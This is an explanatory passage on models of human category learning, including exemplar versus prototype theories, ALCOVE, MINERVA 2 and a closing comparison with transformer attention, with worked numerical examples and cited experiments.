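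New items provide a more direct test, because people cannot recall the label of an item they have never seen. A model that combines prototypes with pure recall must classify new items by the prototypes alone, whereas an exemplar model still compares them with every stored example. In 2002, Nosofsky and Zaki pointed out that Smith and Minda's own experiments had not tested whether prototype models predict generalization correctly. When they added new items to designs of this type, the exemplar model predicted people's answers better than the prototype models did. That result counts against the claim that stored items are used only for recall.

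### What response scaling can and cannot fit

Nosofsky and Zaki also had to explain why the exemplar model had done badly on the early trials with the larger categories. They attributed this to the lack of a response-scaling exponent, γ, in Smith and Minda's main exemplar model. Omitting the exponent amounts to fixing γ at 1.

One of Smith and Minda's examples shows the effect of γ. A word that differs from its category's prototype in one letter shares 29 letters with the seven members of its own category and 13 with the seven members of the other, so 69 percent of the matches favour its own category. It shares five letters with its own category's prototype and one with the other prototype, so comparing it with the prototypes alone gives 83 percent. The percentage is lower with the stored members because each has untypical letters of its own. Setting γ = 2 squares both totals, turning 29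 and 13 into 841 and 169, which again gives 83 percent.

The effect on the exceptions is larger. Suppose people attend equally to all six letters and *c* is 2, the typical value Smith and Minda estimated for early learning when they tried adding γ. The context model then predicts 73 percent correct on the prototypes and 40 percent on the exceptions. The exceptions are already below 50 percent because six of the seven words in the other category resemble them fairly closely. Raising γ to 3 makes the answers more extreme, giving 95 percent on the prototypes and 23 percent on the exceptions. People showed this combination of good and bad performance early on, and no setting of the model without γ could produce it.

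Smith and Minda had anticipated this reply in 1998 and warned that γ "can be a prototype in exemplar clothing". They calculated that an exemplar model most closely matches their prototype model when γ is near 3 and *c* is near 2. From people's early answers, they estimated γ at 3.4 and *c* at 2.0. They thought it simpler to say that people were using prototypes.

Nosofsky and Zaki replied that the original comparison had confused what people store with how decisively they answer. This is a fair point, because a person can rely on exemplars and still choose the better-supported category nearly every time. The exponent γ also lets exemplar models vary how decisively they respond, which many prototype models can already do through the sensitivity parameter *c*. If a prototype model uses exponential similarity, raising exp(−*c* · *d*) to the power γ gives exp(−γ · *c* · *d*), so γ only rescales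 *c*. In an exemplar model, the two parameters have different effects because *c* applies to each similarity before they are added, and γ applies to the totals.

The exponent cannot change which of two cards is easier, however, because raising both ratios of *S*(A) to *S*(B) to the same power preserves their order. Making 1110 easier than 1010 requires more blurred memories, which means a higher *s*. With equal attention to all four features, the context model predicts this order once *s* exceeds about 0.84. At *s* = 0.9 and γ = 10, it predicts 95.6 percent correct on 1110 and 95.2 percent on 1010, so it can match the prototype model's order even when accuracy is high. An exemplar model with both parameters free can fit either order, so finding no advantage for 1010 would not refute exemplar theory. A real advantage would be evidence against a pure prototype model, which cannot produce one.

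Exemplar theorists can describe the shift during learning in the same terms. Practice makes items easier to tell apart, so *c* should rise, and it did in Smith and Minda's own fits. Early on, each memory affects the response to many words, and the exceptions are outweighed by their neighbours. Later, each word mostly retrieves its own memory. A single store of exemplars can therefore produce what looks like a change from prototypes to exemplars, and answers to trained items alone are unlikely to show which account is right.

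### Several prototypes per category

A category can also have more than one summary. Vanpaemel and colleagues tested this possibility with the varying abstraction model. The model divides a category's members into groups, averages each group, and treats the averages as exemplars. One group per category gives the prototype model, and one group per member gives the exemplar model. The five A cards can be grouped in 52 ways and the four B cards in 15, which makes 780 models.

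Vanpaemel and colleagues fitted all 780 models to the thirty data sets that Smith and Minda had collected. Each model had the same five adjustable parameters, so none had the advantage of extra ones. The exemplar model had the best average rank, 82.6, compared with 251.7 for the prototype model. Yet the exemplar model ranked first in only two of the thirty sets, and the prototype model in none. Twenty-five models ranked first in at least one set. This variety may reflect real differences between the experiments, but with so many similar models, small chance variations in the data could also determine which one fits best.

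The models' rankings varied with the conditions of the experiment. In three data sets where people had to answer quickly, the prototype model ranked second on average, behind a model with two averages for category A and one for category B. In two data sets from early in learning, the prototype model ranked 640th and the exemplar model fifth, which agrees with Smith and Minda's finding that small categories produce no prototype stage. The exemplar model still ranked first in the data sets where people were told to use a prototype or a rule.

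The varying abstraction model describes possible groupings but does not explain how a learner arrives at one. In John Anderson's 1991 rational model, the learner adds each new item to the existing cluster most likely to have produced it or starts a new cluster. A coupling parameter controls how readily new clusters form. The model acts like a prototype model when all of a category's members share one cluster, and like an exemplar model when each member has its own. SUSTAIN, a network model that Bradley Love, Douglas Medin and Todd Gureckis published in 2004, begins with a single cluster and adds another when its existing clusters lead it to the wrong category, so regular members can share a cluster while an exception has its own.

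MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026), in *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, replace the flat set of clusters with a tree. Their model is a new version of Cobweb, a program from 1987. Single items sit at the ends of the branches, and each point above them summarizes everything below it. When a new item arrives, the program works down the tree, and at each branching it can add the item to an existing group, start a new group, merge two groups or split one. It picks the option that maximizes the mutual information between groups and features:

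*I*(*X*, *C*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *c*) · log[ *p*(*x*, *c*) / (*p*(*x*) · *p*(*c*)) ]

Here *x* is an item's set of features and *c* is a group (not sensitivity). The quantity is high when knowing an item's group helps a lot in predicting its features. To classify a new item, the program combines predictions from up to 100 points in the tree, giving more weight to those more informative about the item. Both summaries and single items can therefore contribute to its answer.

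On the 5-4 structure, the program's predictions were nearly identical to the context model's, and it correctly predicted that 1010 would be easier than 1110. It also reproduced the shift in Smith and Minda's larger categories, misclassifying the exceptions for several blocks of trials before getting them right.

The timing of the shift depends on a smoothing parameter, α. Before adding any items to a group, the program counts every possible feature value α times. If a group contains one item, with the value 1 on some feature, then an α of 0.1 gives that value a predicted probability of 1.1/1.2, or 0.92. An α of 2 gives it a probability of only 3/5, or 0.6. A high α therefore weakens predictions from single items at first and favours large groups, until the exceptions have appeared often enough to form informative groups of their own.

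MacLellan and colleagues chose α separately for each experiment, using 0.1 for the 5-4 structure, after trying a few values, and 2 for the shift. With α below 0.6, the program classified even the exceptions correctly from the first block, so the value that matched people on the nine cards would not have produced the shift. The tree can behave like either kind of model, but it does not yet predict from the categories alone which behaviour people will show, or for how long.

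## Learning which features matter

The calculations so far have mostly weighted every feature equally, but in real categories some features are far more useful than others. Colour helps to tell a ripe banana from an unripe one, but not from a lemon. A learner has to discover which features are useful from the same examples that reveal the categories. An exemplar model that weights all features equally predicts the wrong order of difficulty for six category problems that Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published in 1961. The usual remedy is to have the model learn which features to attend to, which is information that no single stored item contains.

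### Six ways to sort eight figures

The eight figures are all the combinations of shape (square or triangle), colour (black or white) and size (large or small). The task is to sort them into two categories of four. There are 70 ways to choose the four figures for the first category, but only six types if we group together choices that differ only by swapping features or labels.

In Type I, one feature determines the category, so squares might belong to category A and triangles to category B. Type II requires two features. Black squares and white triangles belong to A, while white squares and black triangles belong to B. Neither shape nor colour alone predicts the category, and size is irrelevant. In Type VI, changing any one feature of any figure moves it to the other category. A learner has to either memorize all eight figures or count whether each has an odd or even number of the properties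 square, black and large.

Types III, IV and V fall in between. In each, one feature correctly sorts all but two of the eight figures. In Type V, for example, squares belong to A and triangles to B, except that the small white square belongs to B and the small white triangle to A.

Shepard and his colleagues tested only six people. *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning* (Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues, 1994) repeated the study with 120 students, each of whom learned two of the six problems. Students classified one figure at a time, saw the right answer after each, and stopped after 32 trials in a row without an error or after 400 trials in total. The order of difficulty matched the original. Type I was easiest, followed by Type II, then Types III, IV and V, which did not differ significantly from one another, and finally Type VI.

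Type II's position is the result that is hard for a similarity-based theory to explain. Suppose the GCM has stored all eight figures, and each mismatching feature multiplies similarity by 0.25. In Type II, the small black square matches itself perfectly (1), differs from the large black square in one feature (0.25), and differs from the two white triangles in two and three features (0.06 and 0.02). Its summed similarity to A is therefore 1.33. Its summed similarity to B is 0.63, because two of B's members differ from it in only one feature. The probability of a correct answer is 0.68, lower than the average for Types III, IV and V. Type II comes out harder than those three problems for any multiplier strictly between 0 and 1, as long as it is the same for all three features.

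### Stretching and shrinking the feature space

The full GCM avoids this prediction by giving each dimension an attention weight. For three dimensions, the distance between items *x* and *y* is:

*d* = *w*₁ · |*x*₁ − *y*₁| + *w*₂ · |*x*₂ − *y*₂| + *w*₃ · |*x*₃ − *y*₃|

The weights add up to 1, so attending more to one dimension means attending less to the others. A large weight stretches the feature space along its dimension, which pushes apart items that differ on it. A small weight shrinks the space along its dimension, and a weight of zero makes items that differ only there identical.

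In the example, each weight was 1/3. The best weights for Type II are 1/2 for shape, 1/2 for colour and zero for size. The large and small black squares then count as identical, so the small black square has two perfect matches in A. A mismatch in shape or colour now multiplies similarity by 0.125 instead of 0.25. The total similarity becomes 2.03 for A and 0.50 for B, and the probability of a correct answer rises to 0.80.

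The table shows the results of the same calculation for all six problems, averaged over the eight figures. The "best attention" column uses the weights that give the highest average. The error counts come from students in Nosofsky and colleagues' experiment, with no further errors counted once a student had mastered a problem.

| Problem | Average errors per student | Equal attention, probability correct | Best attention, probability correct |
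|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | 4 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Type II | 13 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Type III | 24 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Type IV | 26 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Type V | 30 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Type VI | 57 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The model ranks Type II fifth when attention is spread equally across the features, but when attention is divided in the best way, it ranks Type II second, as the students did. Types III to VI gain little or nothing from shifting attention, because every feature is needed to classify some of the figures, and neglecting one makes those figures harder to tell apart.

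Researchers have tested this explanation with items that vary on dimensions people find hard to attend to separately, such as the hue and saturation of a colour. Type II loses its advantage with these items, as it should if selective attention makes it easy.

### How ALCOVE finds the weights

The best weights in the table come from a calculation in which the categories are already known, but a learner has to find them by trial and error. Kruschke's *ALCOVE* turns the GCM into a three-layer neural network that learns the weights this way. The name stands for "attention learning covering map".

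The input layer has a node for each dimension, which holds the current figure's value on that dimension. The middle layer has an exemplar node for each training item, located at the item's position in the feature space. When a figure appears, each exemplar node becomes active in proportion to the figure's similarity to that exemplar, using the attention-weighted distance and the exponential from the GCM. The output layer has a node for each category. Its output is a weighted sum over the exemplar nodes:

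*o*ₖ = Σ *v*ₖⱼ · *a*ⱼ

Here *a*ⱼ is the activity of exemplar node *j*, and *v*ₖⱼ is the association weight between that exemplar and category *k*. The category with the larger output is the more likely answer.

ALCOVE then receives the correct answer. The target *t* is high for the correct category and low for the other, and the error is the difference between target and output. Each association weight changes according to the error and the activity of its exemplar node:

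change in *v*ₖⱼ = *λ* · (*t*ₖ − *o*ₖ) · *a*ⱼ

The learning rate *λ* sets the size of the steps. If the output already matches the target, nothing changes, whereas the basic GCM adds another equally strong copy of an item each time it appears. Association weights can also become negative, so a memory can count against a category.

ALCOVE uses the same error to adjust attention. Suppose it has started to associate the small black square with category A and now receives the large black square, also in A. Its output for A is too low. The small black square's node supports A, but the difference in size limits the node's activity, so reducing attention to size would reduce the error. If the small white square's node is also active and supports B, increasing attention to colour would reduce that node's activity. ALCOVE adds up these effects over all the exemplar nodes and moves each attention weight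 a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Over many trials of Type II, attention to size declines while attention to shape and colour remains.

ALCOVE cannot shift attention until it has learned some associations, because an exemplar node with no associations doesn't favor either category. Kruschke showed the effect of this delay in a simulation where most items followed a simple rule on one dimension and two exceptions came up four times as often. ALCOVE did better on the exceptions at first, because frequent items build associations quickly. Once it shifted attention away from the irrelevant dimension, all the rule-following items improved together and overtook the exceptions. Kruschke presented this as a demonstration and had not yet compared it with people's performance.

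### Testing the two kinds of learning

Separate evidence suggests that people learn from errors rather than only accumulating examples. In an experiment by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower, category A came up on 25 percent of trials and category B on 75 percent. One feature occurred in 60 percent of A's members and 20 percent of B's. It therefore appeared equally often with each category (0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75 × 0.2), so someone who saw it alone should have judged A and B equally likely, but people thought A was more likely.

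A model that simply adds up stored exemplars predicts a probability of at most 50 percent for A. The prediction is lower if the exemplars blur together, because most of them belong to B. Learning from errors can produce a higher probability, because other features predict B better and take over most of the association with B, which leaves this feature more strongly associated with A. Nosofsky, Kruschke and McKinley compared several models on this design and on an extended version of Medin and Schaffer's in *Combining Exemplar-Based Category Representations and Connectionist Learning Rules* (1992). Only the network that combined exemplar nodes with error-driven learning reproduced all the main results.

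Nosofsky and colleagues fitted ALCOVE to the students' error rates on the six problems over the first 16 blocks of trials, a total of 96 data points. With four adjustable parameters held constant across the problems, ALCOVE accounted for 95.5 percent of the variance. When they set the learning rate for attention to zero, the figure fell to 85.3 percent. The restricted model also learned Type I too slowly and wrongly predicted that Type II would be harder than Types III and IV. The wrong order is a more serious failure than the poorer fit, because it is what similarity without selective attention predicts. The error rates are averages over students, so they do not establish that each student's attention shifted gradually, as it does in ALCOVE.

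Three rival models, including Anderson's rational model and the configural-cue model, accounted for 84 to 88 percent of the variance. The configural-cue model learns associations for single features, pairs and triples. It learned Type III too easily because Type III has three pairs of features that always indicate category A, such as "black square", whereas Type II has only two. Nosofsky and colleagues then let this model adjust how fast it learned about each dimension or combination of dimensions. Type II became slightly easier than Type III, but the difference was still much smaller than it is for people. The model used every partly informative cue at once, while people seem to concentrate on a few.

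### An abstraction inside the similarity measure

ALCOVE's attention weights are arguably an abstraction, even though exemplar models are supposed to store only instances. An abstraction is information about a category as a whole that leaves out details of its individual members. A weight of zero on size, for example, means that size makes no difference to these categories. No single figure contains that information. ALCOVE learns it from errors on the whole set and then applies it to every new item.

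Changing how much a learner attends to each feature can reverse its answer even when its stored examples stay the same. Suppose a learner has stored a small black square in category A and a large white triangle in category B, and is then shown a small black triangle. If it weights size, color and shape equally, with the same sensitivity as before, the new triangle's similarity is 0.25 to the square and 0.06 to the stored triangle, so the learner answers A with a probability of 0.80. If earlier problems have taught it to attend only to shape, the similarities become 0.02 and 1, and the probability of A drops below 0.02.

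Exemplar theorists can reply that ALCOVE still has no summary of either category. Its attention weights do not describe what a member of A looks like, and they would be the same if the labels A and B were swapped. ALCOVE also needs its stored exemplars to classify anything, whereas a prototype model can discard every member and still classify.

This reply shows that ALCOVE does not store a prototype under another name, but not that it stores only instances. When Nosofsky and colleagues turned off attention learning, ALCOVE kept an exemplar node for every figure but still misplaced Type II in the order of difficulty. Part of its success at generalizing therefore depends on attention weights, which it learns from the instances and stores separately. These weights describe the contrast between two categories more than either category alone, so they are a more limited abstraction than a prototype.

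ALCOVE can stretch the feature space along the dimensions it starts with but, as Kruschke points out, it cannot stretch the space diagonally. People, too, take longer to learn categories with a diagonal boundary than categories that one dimension separates. Unlike deep networks, which learn their own features, ALCOVE cannot create a better dimension.

### When memories override similarity

Statisticians use a method with nearly the same form as ALCOVE, called kernel logistic regression. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two items. The method computes a new item's similarity to each stored item, multiplies each similarity by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability with an S-shaped curve called the logistic function. ALCOVE does the same with the difference between its two category outputs. The GCM fits the pattern too, since

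*S*(A) / (*S*(A) + *S*(B)) = logistic(log *S*(A) − log *S*(B))

so it applies the same curve to the logarithms of the summed similarities.

The connection is useful because statisticians have studied when such methods generalize well, and similarity alone does not guarantee it. With a free weight for every stored item, the usual kernels can reproduce any set of training labels perfectly, including random ones. Suppose two items have a similarity of 0.99 but belong to opposite categories, with targets of 1 and −1. Weights of 100 and −100 reproduce both targets exactly, because 100 − 99 = 1 and 99 − 100 = −1. A similarity measure is meant to make the model treat similar items alike, but weights this large cancel that effect. The resulting model may fit its training items perfectly and do badly on new ones, which statisticians call overfitting.

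The standard remedy is regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights to the error the method minimizes. If the penalty is 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights, the best weights for the two similar items fall from 100 and −100 to about 1 and −1. Their outputs fall to about 0.01 and −0.01, so the model barely distinguishes the two items. The same penalty hardly affects an isolated item with a target of 1, its output falling only to about 0.99. Regularization therefore mostly suppresses the memorization of items whose targets conflict with those of close neighbours.

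ALCOVE has no explicit penalty, but a low learning rate has a similar effect because it limits how much any one item can change the weights. This works best when each training item is new, because every error is then a generalization error. If the same few items repeat, as in most laboratory experiments, ALCOVE can eventually fit all of them even if the categories have no structure. A model that keeps every example can therefore generalize well or badly, depending on its similarity measure and on how much it adjusts to fit a single example.

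### Far from every stored item

Regularization does not settle how a model should classify an item that resembles nothing in memory. Suppose A has one member at 1 on a line, B has one member at 2, and *c* is 2. The GCM assigns a new item to B with a probability of 0.88, whether the item is at 3 or at 100. Both similarities are minute at 100, but their ratio is the same as at 3. The GCM can therefore extend a simple boundary indefinitely, always favouring the category with the nearer members. ALCOVE uses the difference between its outputs, which shrinks towards zero as the item moves farther away, so the probability of each category approaches 0.5.

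In 1998, Michael Erickson and John Kruschke reported an experiment in which people learned to classify figures that mostly followed a rule on one dimension, with a few exceptions. When tested on figures outside the range of the training items, people tended to apply the rule even to a figure whose closest trained neighbour was an exception. Erickson and Kruschke proposed a hybrid model that combines a rule with an exemplar network like ALCOVE and learns how much to rely on each for a given item.

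Conaway and Kurtz (2016), in *Similar to the category, but not the exemplars*, used a design in which adjusting attention weights cannot correct the exemplar model's predictions. Students learned to classify squares that varied in size and shade. One category might contain small dark squares and large light ones, and the other only small light ones. Nobody saw large dark squares until the test. A large dark square differs from each cluster of the first category on one dimension and from the second category on both, so it cannot be closer to the second category, however a person divides attention between size and shade.

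Of 30 students, 20 mostly put the large dark squares in the first category, as the GCM predicts. But nine put at least six of the nine test squares in the second category, as though the categories depended on whether size and shade went together. Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) found in *Distinguishing Rule and Exemplar-Based Generalization in Learning Systems* that standard neural networks lean towards exemplar-based extrapolation, like most of these students.

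Conaway and Kurtz found such a minority again in a second experiment, which added three more untrained regions. These eight students, out of 30, also answered systematically in the other regions, so they were not guessing. In a third experiment, 14 of 31 students extended the more distant category to the new squares. Only two of the 14 rated those squares as more like that category. The other 12 classified them against their own judgments of similarity, so a change in how they saw the squares doesn't explain their answers.

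Conaway and Kurtz explain the split with DIVA, a network that learns to reproduce the features of each category's members and assigns a new item to the category that reproduces it best. DIVA can learn the relation between size and shade within a category, and it produces both patterns of answers. A model that combines exemplars and rules fits the results of this kind of experiment considerably better, and neither part is enough alone. It assumes that some people compare new items with exemplars, including test items they have already classified, while others follow simple logical rules.

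However, similarity still influences people who have a rule. *Ignore Similarity If You Can*, a modelling study of how exemplars affect the use of rules, describes experiments in which people received a perfectly reliable rule and some examples of it. When they classified new items, their answers still depended on how closely the items resembled the examples, even when this led them to break the rule.

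## Averages computed at the moment of retrieval

The GCM and ALCOVE take an item and give the probability of a category. People can also start from a category and come up with an item, as when someone hears the word "bird" and pictures a fairly typical bird. Hintzman's MINERVA 2, a computer model of memory, can produce a typical member on request without a stored prototype, using only its stored traces. Hintzman (1986) applied the model to category learning in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, two years after introducing it.

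In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton made composite portraits by exposing one photographic plate to a series of faces, and Thomas Huxley used them as an analogy for how abstract ideas form. The faces blend as the plate is exposed, and nobody can separate them afterwards. Richard Semon proposed in 1909 that each experience leaves its own trace and that blending happens later, when a cue activates many similar traces together. He compared this to a choir, in which the shared tune drowns out the peculiarities of each voice. Hintzman independently arrived at the same idea and made it precise enough to simulate.

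### One probe, every trace

A trace in MINERVA 2 is a list of features, each with the value 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means the trace has no information about that feature. Learning copies each feature of an experience into a new trace with probability *L*. Forgetting resets each remaining feature to 0 with probability *F*. Storing a quarter of the features therefore has the same effect as storing them all and then forgetting three-quarters. An experience that happens twice leaves two traces.

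Retrieval starts with a probe, which is another list of features. The model compares the probe *P* with every trace *T* at once. For trace *i*, the similarity and activation are:

*S*(*i*) = Σⱼ *P*(*j*) · *T*(*i*, *j*) / *N*

*A*(*i*) = *S*(*i*)³

*N* is the number of features that have a nonzero value in the probe, the trace or both. Similarity is 1 for a perfect match, 0 when matches and mismatches balance, and −1 for an exact opposite. Cubing the similarity keeps its sign and reduces the influence of weak matches. Without cubing, four traces with a similarity of 0.2 would together count as much as one with a similarity of 0.8. With cubing, the activations are 0.008 and 0.512, so it would take 64 of the weaker traces to equal the stronger one.

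Memory's reply to the probe, called the echo, has an intensity and a content:

intensity = Σᵢ *A*(*i*)

content of feature *j* = Σᵢ *A*(*i*) · *T*(*i*, *j*)

Intensity is the total activation, and it signals familiarity. *Judgments of Frequency and Recognition Memory in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (Hintzman, 1988) used the model to simulate how people recognize items and judge how often they have seen them. Content is the sum of all the traces, each weighted by its activation.

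Suppose the prototype is (1, 1, 1, 1) and memory holds four traces, each with a different feature flipped to −1. If the probe is the prototype, it matches each trace on three features and differs on one, so each similarity is 0.5 and each activation is 0.125. On every feature, three traces contribute 0.125 and one contributes −0.125. The echo's content is therefore (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which is the prototype's pattern at a lower strength, although no trace has that pattern. If the probe is instead a stored trace, such as (−1, 1, 1, 1), its similarity is 1 to itself and 0 to the other three, so the echo's content is that trace alone and its intensity is 1, compared with 0.5 for the prototype.

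Getting the prototype back is less impressive when the probe already contained it, since echoes tend to resemble their probes. A better test is to add four features encoding the category's name to each trace and probe with the name alone. The pattern part of the probe is blank, so any pattern in the echo must come from memory. The name matches four of the eight features in every trace, so the similarities are again 0.5 and the pattern part of the echo is again (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

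Hintzman did this with larger lists, using ten features for the name and thirteen for the pattern. Memory held three categories of 3, 6 and 9 members, and each member differed from its prototype in four features. When he probed with the names, the average correlations between echo and prototype were 0.62, 0.73 and 0.79, in order of category size. In one example from the largest category, the echo had the wrong sign on only one feature, so it was closer to the prototype than any stored member.

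### Forgetting the members and keeping the average

Hintzman used the same three categories to simulate the slower forgetting of prototypes that Posner and Keele had reported. The probes were now patterns without names, and the model chose the category whose name best matched the name part of the echo. He tested 300 simulated learners before and after randomly erasing three-quarters of the features in their memories.

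In all three categories, accuracy on the prototypes fell less than accuracy on the old patterns. Immediately after learning, an old pattern has a trace that matches it perfectly. After forgetting, that trace retains on average only about three of its thirteen pattern features and two or three of its ten name features, and may no longer lead to the right name. Naming the prototype depends on many traces, because it resembles every member of its category moderately well. These traces have lost different features, so some still supply what others lack. The model stores no prototypes, so it can explain the difference without assuming that prototypes decay more slowly.

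The simulated learners forgot faster than people do, especially on new patterns from the larger categories. Storing six copies of each pattern instead of one slowed the forgetting and brought the results closer to human data. Hintzman did not try to fit the numbers exactly, so the simulations show that stored traces are enough to produce the effects seen in people, but not how large each effect should be.

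The model also casts doubt on Posner and Keele's finding that more varied training helps people classify highly distorted new patterns. When MINERVA 2 stores one trace per pattern, it does better after training on less varied patterns. But Posner and Keele had trained people until they reached a fixed level of accuracy, and those with the more varied patterns needed many more trials. When Hintzman stored ten copies of each moderately distorted pattern and one copy of each slightly distorted pattern, the model did better with the moderately distorted patterns in nine of twelve comparisons, including all six that involved new distortions. Donald Homa and Janet Cultice gave people equal numbers of trials and found better transfer after training on slightly distorted patterns. The apparent benefit of variety in dot-pattern experiments may therefore come from extra practice.

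Echo intensity can also explain some recognition errors. In an experiment by Julie Omohundro, people had to pick the old pattern from a set of three. The two new patterns were equally far from the old one, but one lay towards the category's prototype and the other away from it. A week after training, people wrongly chose the one nearer the prototype 28 percent of the time in a category of four and 39 percent in a category of twelve. They chose the other new pattern only 14 and 18 percent of the time. Omohundro had predicted these errors by assuming that people store a prototype, and store it more reliably for large categories. Nosofsky reproduced them using summed similarity to the stored patterns, which plays the same role as echo intensity, and got 32 and 38 percent for the pattern nearer the prototype. That pattern is more familiar because it is also closer to the other members of the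 category.

Renée Elio and John Anderson found a result that is harder for exemplar models to explain. They tested people on new items that were equally similar to two stored members of a category, and people did better when those two members also resembled each other. Elio and Anderson concluded that people had stored a generalization about what the two members had in common. MINERVA 2's first echo shows no reliable difference, with 70.9 percent correct when the members resemble each other and 68.2 percent when they do not.

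Hintzman found a difference by feeding the echo back into memory as a new probe. He had introduced this step because a first echo is usually a noisy version of a name. The fed-back echo more strongly activates traces that resemble it, and three or four rounds normally produce an almost perfect copy of one stored name. Similar traces also reinforce each other during feedback. After two rounds, accuracy was 72.1 percent in the condition with similar members and 57.0 percent in the control condition. Although feedback is meant to clean up answers, the model produces the effect mainly because feedback made the control condition worse.

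### Instances in concepts and skills

Lee Brooks argued in 1978 that people often classify things non-analytically. They notice that a new thing resembles a particular one they know and treat it the same way, without working out which features matter. In one of his experiments, people learned to associate letter strings with words. They did not know that two artificial grammars had generated the strings, yet they could later sort new strings by grammar better than chance. Brooks treated each known individual as a single unit of memory, whereas MINERVA 2 stores a separate trace for every encounter, so a family's own dog would have thousands of traces.

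Gordon Logan's 1988 instance theory explains skill as the retrieval of stored experiences. In alphabet arithmetic, where A + 2 = C, a beginner counts through the letters, and each solution leaves a trace of the problem and its answer. When the same problem comes up again, counting races against the retrieval of each trace, and the person gives whichever answer arrives first. The more traces there are, the sooner one is likely to be retrieved. If retrieving one trace takes four seconds on average and the times follow an exponential distribution, the fastest of two traces takes two seconds on average and the fastest of four takes one. Practice therefore brings large gains at first and smaller ones later, as it does in many skills, even if the person never gets faster at counting.

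In Logan's theory, skill is mostly recall. Traces of A + 2 speed up the answer to A + 2, but a person given an unpractised letter has to count again. In MINERVA 2, by contrast, a trace contributes to the answer for anything similar to it. In both theories, people store every experience, but the theories differ in how similar a probe must be to a trace to retrieve it.

Similarity may also explain some transfer in physical skills. Gorman and Goldstone (2022), in *An instance-based model account of the benefits of varied practice*, trained people to launch a projectile under either constant or varied conditions. Researchers often credit varied practice with building a general schema of the task, but much of that research had not accounted for differences in similarity between the two kinds of training. Gorman and Goldstone instead proposed an account based on stored instances. Johns, Jamieson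 and colleagues (2025), in *Instance memory models as a general computational framework for exploring language processing*, write that such models have also succeeded in other areas, including attention, decision-making and language.

### Whether the timing matters

MINERVA 2 does produce abstractions in the ordinary sense, because its echo to a category name describes the category as a whole and leaves out most of what distinguishes the members. Hintzman agreed. Although the title of his paper puts "schema abstraction" in quotation marks, he wrote that the model retrieves an abstract idea that it never stored. He also allowed that someone who reflects on such an idea could store a trace of the reflection, but he claimed that people do not need a stored abstraction to classify.

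Even if both theories end with a summary, it matters when the summary forms, because one formed at retrieval can vary with the probe. In the earlier example, suppose the probe contains the category name and a first feature of −1. Its similarity is 0.625 to the trace that has this value and 0.375 to each of the other three. The pattern part of the echo becomes (−0.09, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30), with a negative first feature like the unusual member's. When the probe contained only the name, the same four traces gave a positive first feature. A single stored prototype would be (1, 1, 1, 1) in both cases. The cube matters here because with uncubed similarities the first feature would be 0.5, the opposite sign from the value in the probe.

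People's categories do shift in this way. In a study by Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben, people who read about secretaries drinking a beverage on their morning break ranked tea as a more typical beverage than milk. After reading about a truck driver having a doughnut and a beverage at a truck stop, people ranked milk above tea. Coffee came first both times, and people judge tea to be more like coffee than milk is, so distance from one fixed prototype cannot produce both orders. Hintzman simulated the effect by adding four context features to each trace. When a pattern resembled a category member stored only in context B, the model classified it correctly 87.5 percent of the time in context B and 45.0 percent of the time in context A, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

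Word meanings raise the same problem on a larger scale. Jones (2018), in *When does abstraction occur in semantic memory*, points out that most computer models of word meaning are prototype models. They learn from large collections of text and compress all of a word's uses into one list of numbers. The list for "bank" is an average of its financial and riverside senses, weighted towards the more common one. Peter Kwantes adapted MINERVA 2 to text in 2005. His model stores a record of the documents in which each word occurred and builds a word's meaning only when that word serves as a probe. Two synonyms that never occur in the same document can still produce similar echoes, because both activate other words that occur in the same kinds of document.

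Jones acknowledges that this can look like cheating, since a model that keeps all the data can compute any summary it needs. He replies that the theory makes a substantial claim, that people may have no separate store of meanings. Exemplar models learn quickly but must do most of their computation at retrieval, which makes them impractical for something like a search engine. A prototype model could instead store several prototypes for "bank", one for each sense. That handles the ambiguity as long as the learner has separated the senses before anyone asks about them. With stored traces, the learner can also draw distinctions that nobody anticipated.

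A summary that varies with the probe does not strictly require separate traces, however. In the 1980s, Janet Metcalfe Eich argued that combining experiences at retrieval gives the same results as combining them during learning. Hintzman replied that his model has to compute each trace's similarity separately in order to cube it. Kelly, Mewhort and West, in *The memory tesseract*, later proved that MINERVA 2 is equivalent to a memory that combines all experiences in a single four-dimensional table. The algebra is short when every trace is complete, so that *N* is the same for all of them. Writing out the cube gives:

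content of feature *j* = (1/*N*³) · Σ *P*(*k*) · *P*(*l*) · *P*(*m*) · [Σᵢ *T*(*i*, *k*) · *T*(*i*, *l*) · *T*(*i*, *m*) · *T*(*i*, *j*)]

The outer sum covers every choice of *k*, *l* and *m*. The part in square brackets does not involve the probe. A learner could therefore keep a running total for each combination of four features, discard each experience after adding it, and still produce exactly the same echoes. Eighteen traces of 23 features take up 414 numbers, while the table of totals has 23⁴, or 279,841, entries. But the table would stay that size however many experiences the learner added.

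It therefore matters less when a learner adds its experiences together than how much information the sum preserves. Unlike a prototype, the large table keeps enough information about which features occurred together to produce different summaries for different probes.

### The same sum in neural networks

Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, compute a similar sum in a step called attention. Each token (a word or part of a word) in the text has a key, which determines when attention retrieves it, and a value, which is the information retrieved. The token being processed supplies a query. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, write the result as a sum of the values, weighted in proportion to exp(*q* · *k* / √*D*), where *q* is the query, *k* the key and *D* the number of features in each. Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed in 2020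 that this matches one retrieval step in a modern Hopfield network, a type of associative memory, and *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) sets out the correspondence in matrix form. Like the cube in MINERVA 2, the exponential increases the relative influence of the closest matches. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) explains that attention in a memory task can fall almost entirely on one item when the query matches it, and spread almost evenly when nothing matches. But MINERVA 2 uses the same features to find a trace and to report its content, while a transformer learns separate transformations for queries, keys and values. Attention weights always add up to 1, so their total cannot measure familiarity as echo intensity does. Attention is also only one step among many. In a small transformer analysed in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context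 learning in transformers* (2026), it appears to pool representations built by earlier layers, and a later layer then processes the result. Most importantly, attention retrieves items from the text the model is processing, not from the examples on which it trained.

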